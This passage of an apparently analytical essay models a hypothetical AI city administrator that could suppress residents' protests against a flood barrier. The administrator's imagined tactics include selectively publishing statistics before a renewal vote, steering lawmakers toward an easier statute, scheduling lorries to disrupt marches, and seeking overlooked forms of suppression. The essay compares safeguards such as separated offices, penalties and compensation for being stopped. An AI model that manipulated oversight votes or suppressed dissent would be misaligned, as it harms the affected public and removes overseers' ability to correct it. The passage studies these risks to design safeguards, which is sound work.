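A legislature could weaken the incentive by making the mandate expire, so that the administrator had less time to benefit from suppression. In the earlier example, a campaign to weaken residents' wish for the river used up 30 points and saved 20 for each barrier. If the mandate expired after one barrier, and the administrator placed no value on later ones, the campaign would leave it 10 points worse off.

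But an expiry date can make other protests more threatening. If the barrier takes ten months to build and the mandate lasts for twelve, a three-month sit-in loses the administrator all 100 points. Renewal creates another problem if the administrator values what happens after it. With nine more barriers planned, each extra percentage point in the chance of renewal could be worth up to 9 points, so the administrator has a reason to publish statistics selectively in the months before the vote.

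A legislature might instead tie the objective to whatever statute is in force, so that the administrator loses nothing when the council adds river access to the list of goals. But this could give the administrator a reason to seek an easier statute. For example, it would score very well under an amendment that awarded 100 points for a park bench.

The amendment procedure therefore needs protection from the administrator's influence. Farquhar and colleagues describe work by Armstrong and others on agents that cannot influence how they learn their objective. One proposal bases the objective on what people would have decided if the agent had taken no action. The administrator would then get no credit for an easier law it helped bring about, but somebody would still have to estimate how the council would have voted if the administrator had done nothing. Simpler protections include having an independent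 office publish the figures and holding the vote on a date the administrator can't change.

In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) would give the people affected more direct control. Drawing on early modern Protestant political thought, they argue that the people and their representative institutions must authorise any algorithmic system that performs public functions. Local bodies such as tenant councils could approve or reject its use in their own areas, and individuals could refuse to submit to a system that intrudes on conscience, without having to prove that it had already harmed them.

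If the riverside neighbourhood could reject the administrator, its objection would no longer depend on whether a march impressed the city council. However, the administrator would then need to win over only a few hundred households, and it might be easier to do that dishonestly than to win over a whole city the same way. The neighbourhood's refusal could also leave people further inland without a barrier, so the right to refuse would need a limit where one area's decision puts another at risk.

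### Taking away permits, police and media

A city could leave the objective alone and give the administrator fewer ways to act on it. Suppose independent offices handled permits and policing, and another published the city's news. The administrator's best remaining method might lose it 10 points and lower the residents' chance of success only from 30 to 22 per cent. It would then lose 10 points to save 8, so it would have no reason to suppress the protest.

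Formally separating the offices may not be enough. The permit office would probably rely on the administrator to know when lorries needed the main street, and the administrator could schedule them for Thursday afternoon. If the permit office had its own fixed objective, such as keeping traffic moving, it would have a separate reason to discourage marches. The city might also give the administrator its powers back after a bad flood, when its request for them would sound most reasonable.

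Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider a more extreme case, in which a small group uses AI systems loyal to it to seize power. They warn that replacing human workers with such systems could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would help a city too, because if the permit office and the barrier project used copies of the same model, a fault in its training could affect both.

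A government could also refuse to use AI agents, or restrict them severely. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when this would be right, but they give reasons for doubt. AI agents could provide better public services, a government might need them to supervise private AI systems, and it would face pressure to keep up with foreign rivals. These reasons are much weaker for the permit desk, because a city could let AI design the barrier and still pay a few people to decide where a march may go.

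### Tolerating a protest and learning from it

How the administrator treats the residents depends on the safeguard, even where all the safeguards prevent suppression. The table uses the 88-point route and, where there is a penalty for suppression, assumes it is 30 points.

| Safeguard | Leave alone | Move the route | Suppress | Administrator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 88 | 93 | Suppress |
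| Target of 60, using the fewest resources | 70 | 88 | 93 | Leave alone |
| Target of 90 | 70 | 88 | 93 | Suppress |
| Quantilizer, top tenth | 70 | 88 | 93 | Move the route (80%) or suppress (20%) |
| Penalty for suppression | 70 | 88 | 63 | Move the route |
| No effective method is lawful or available | 70 | 88 | – | Move the route |
| No credit for any reduction in protest | 70 | 61.6 | 65 | Leave alone |
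| No credit for reductions through permits, police or publicity | 70 | 88 | 65 | Move the route |
| Full compensation for being stopped | 100 | 88 | 95 | Leave alone |
| Incomplete preferences | 100 or 0 | 88 | 95 or −5 | Leave alone |

If losing the barrier still counts against the administrator's objective, but it would gain nothing overall by suppressing the protest, it has a reason to give the residents what they want. An administrator whose objective is unaffected by the loss would ignore the residents and continue until somebody stops it. The residents may well prefer the first kind, although it has a stronger incentive to find a form of suppression that the designers overlooked.

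The administrator moves the route because the residents have a 30 per cent chance of winning, not because it has learned anything. It would do the same for people with a foolish demand and an equal chance. If the residents' chance were below 12 per cent, leaving them alone would score more than 88, and the administrator would keep the old route however good their case was. A poor neighbourhood with few organisers would therefore get less from the administrator than a rich one with several lawyers.

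Tolerance can still help people learn. Suppose the barrier would really do the city 50 points of harm. Leaving the protest alone then improves the city's expected result by 19 points compared with suppressing it, because the residents keep their 30 per cent chance of persuading the council. An administrator that could itself recognise the harm and cancel the barrier would improve the expected result by another 35 points. But if the barrier is really worth 100 points to the city, tolerating the protest lowers the expected result by 23 points.

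Of these safeguards, only a goal tied to an amendable statute and an instruction to follow the law's purpose would let an objection change what the administrator aims for. With an amendable statute, the council learns from the objection, while an administrator told to follow the law's purpose has to interpret what the legislature was trying to protect. Uncertainty about the objective would let the administrator learn from the residents directly, but in the earlier example it would suppress them once it was more than about 96 per cent confident in the barrier. A law protecting the march, with a separate office to issue the permit, would still apply at 99 per cent confidence, when the administrator would no longer listen to the residents but the council still might.
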